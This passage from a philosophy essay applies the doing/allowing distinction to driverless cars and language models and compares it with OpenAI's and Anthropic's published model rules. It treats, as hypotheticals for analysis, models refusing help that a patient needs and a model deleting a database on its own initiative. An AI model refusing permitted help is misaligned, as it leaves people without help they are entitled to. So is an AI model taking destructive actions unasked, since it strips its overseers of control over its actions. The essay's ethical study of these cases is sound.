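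The answer depends partly on why the distinction between doing and allowing matters. Samuel Scheffler defends it by appealing to what people need in order to understand themselves as agents subject to norms. A machine without a point of view might have no such need. Kamm gives a central place to the victim's inviolability, which doesn't depend on what the agent is like. But she also thinks letting die is more acceptable than killing partly because saving the victim would impose on the agent, and it is unclear who bears that imposition when the agent is a machine.

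Woollard thinks we may have to decide how to regard a driverless car's behaviour. If an ordinary car skids towards a pedestrian and the driver is too frightened to swerve, we count the driver as doing harm, because we treat the car as an extension of the driver's body. We have no settled practice for attributing the behaviour of a driverless car. We could attribute it to the owner or the maker, or treat the car as an agent in its own right. She thinks any of these could be a legitimate extension of existing morality.

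The other half of Woollard's defence, the permission to allow harm, is much weaker for machines. She uses Geoff Keeling's example of a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd. A driverless car could save the crowd by accelerating into the motorcyclist, who would die. Keeling thinks requiring this would be too demanding. Woollard leaves open whether killing the motorcyclist is permissible, but asks who would bear the demand if it is. If the car is empty, nobody has to risk their body. The car has no claim to its own body as a person does, and its programmers have to decide how it will react anyway. Society could allow driverless cars on the road only if they intervene in such cases. The demand might still be too great if the makers faced legal liability, or if the behaviour were too hard to program safely.

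Much of this carries over to language models. If a model gives out the gas recipe, the neighbour has the same claim not to be poisoned as if a chemist had supplied it, though the user's free choice makes this case more complicated than the hospital case. A model's refusal to help the patient can't be justified by a right over its own body or time. The computers belong to a company, and Woollard thinks permissions to withhold property are weaker than permissions to withhold one's body, and depend more on convention. So on her view a model's harmful refusal may be harder to justify than a human stranger's. The company might reply that it could be sued over bad medical advice, but the strength of that reply depends on the law and on what we expect of companies that offer such models.

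An agent that works with a user's money or mailbox is closer to a car with a passenger. Requiring it to spend the user's savings on a stranger in need would put the user's belongings at the stranger's service, which Woollard's permission to allow harm is meant to prevent.

### What do developers' rules say?

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules for how their models should behave. The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives the highest authority to "root" rules, which no user or developer can override. Most of them are prohibitions, for example on contributing to catastrophic risks or causing direct physical harm. If two root rules conflict, the model should "default to inaction". OpenAI described its hard rules in much the same way in March 2026, and the August 2026 changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* mainly concern other matters.

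The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 includes a few hard constraints, which restrict what Claude does without making it responsible for preventing the same things. Claude must never help with an attack using biological weapons, but it need not always act to stop one. Anthropic notes that Claude can therefore always obey all the hard constraints at once by refusing.

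As Bennett's test would lead us to expect, these prohibitions exclude only a tiny share of possible outputs. By the earlier estimates, a rule against giving this user a working gas recipe excludes at most about one output in 10<sup>597</sup>, while a rule requiring advice that will keep the patient well permits at most about one in 10<sup>27</sup>. One short refusal can satisfy any number of prohibitions. Compliance with requirements is harder to guarantee, and two of them might call for incompatible replies. This is a practical reason to write the firmest rules as prohibitions, and a developer who accepts the neutrality thesis could accept it too.

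But both companies also give weight to harm that their models allow. Anthropic warns that an unhelpful reply is never automatically safe. OpenAI lists helpfulness among its general principles and commits to giving ChatGPT's users easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information. In September 2025, it replaced its guidance on refusals with "safe completion", which is meant to make replies near a safety boundary more helpful. Since December 2025, it has also instructed the model, in its principles for users under 18, to prioritise prevention and early intervention when there is a credible risk. Almost any output would break that rule, so by Bennett's test a model that breaks it will usually be allowing harm.

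The rules also differ from Bennett's test in what they take into account. OpenAI's ban on facilitating the most serious harms presumably covers a recipe for a chemical weapon even if the user already owns a book that contains it. Under Bennett's test, the model might count as having allowed the resulting deaths, or its reply might be irrelevant to them. The ban is closer to Woollard's repaired test, which depends on whether the model wrote the steps. For less extreme requests, Anthropic asks Claude to weigh how much difference its help makes, given what is already freely available.

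Anthropic holds Claude to a higher standard for harm it causes directly than for harm that comes about through other people's free choices. Bennett's test ignores that difference, and he doubted that the difference matters morally when one person hires another to kill. Anthropic also judges what Claude does unprompted more strictly than what it does on instruction. Under these rules, a model that deletes a database on its own initiative bears more responsibility than one that follows a reasonable instruction to delete it, though Bennett's test counts both deletions as doings.

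"Default to inaction" looks most like a rule about doing and allowing, but it doesn't specify what counts as inaction for a model. If inaction means an empty output, then following the rule in the mine with the watchdog would cut the power and suffocate a miner, which Bennett's test counts as a doing. If it means leaving events on the course they would otherwise take, the model would have to write something to keep the ventilation running, and we would again need to know what would have happened without the model, as we did for Donagan's test.
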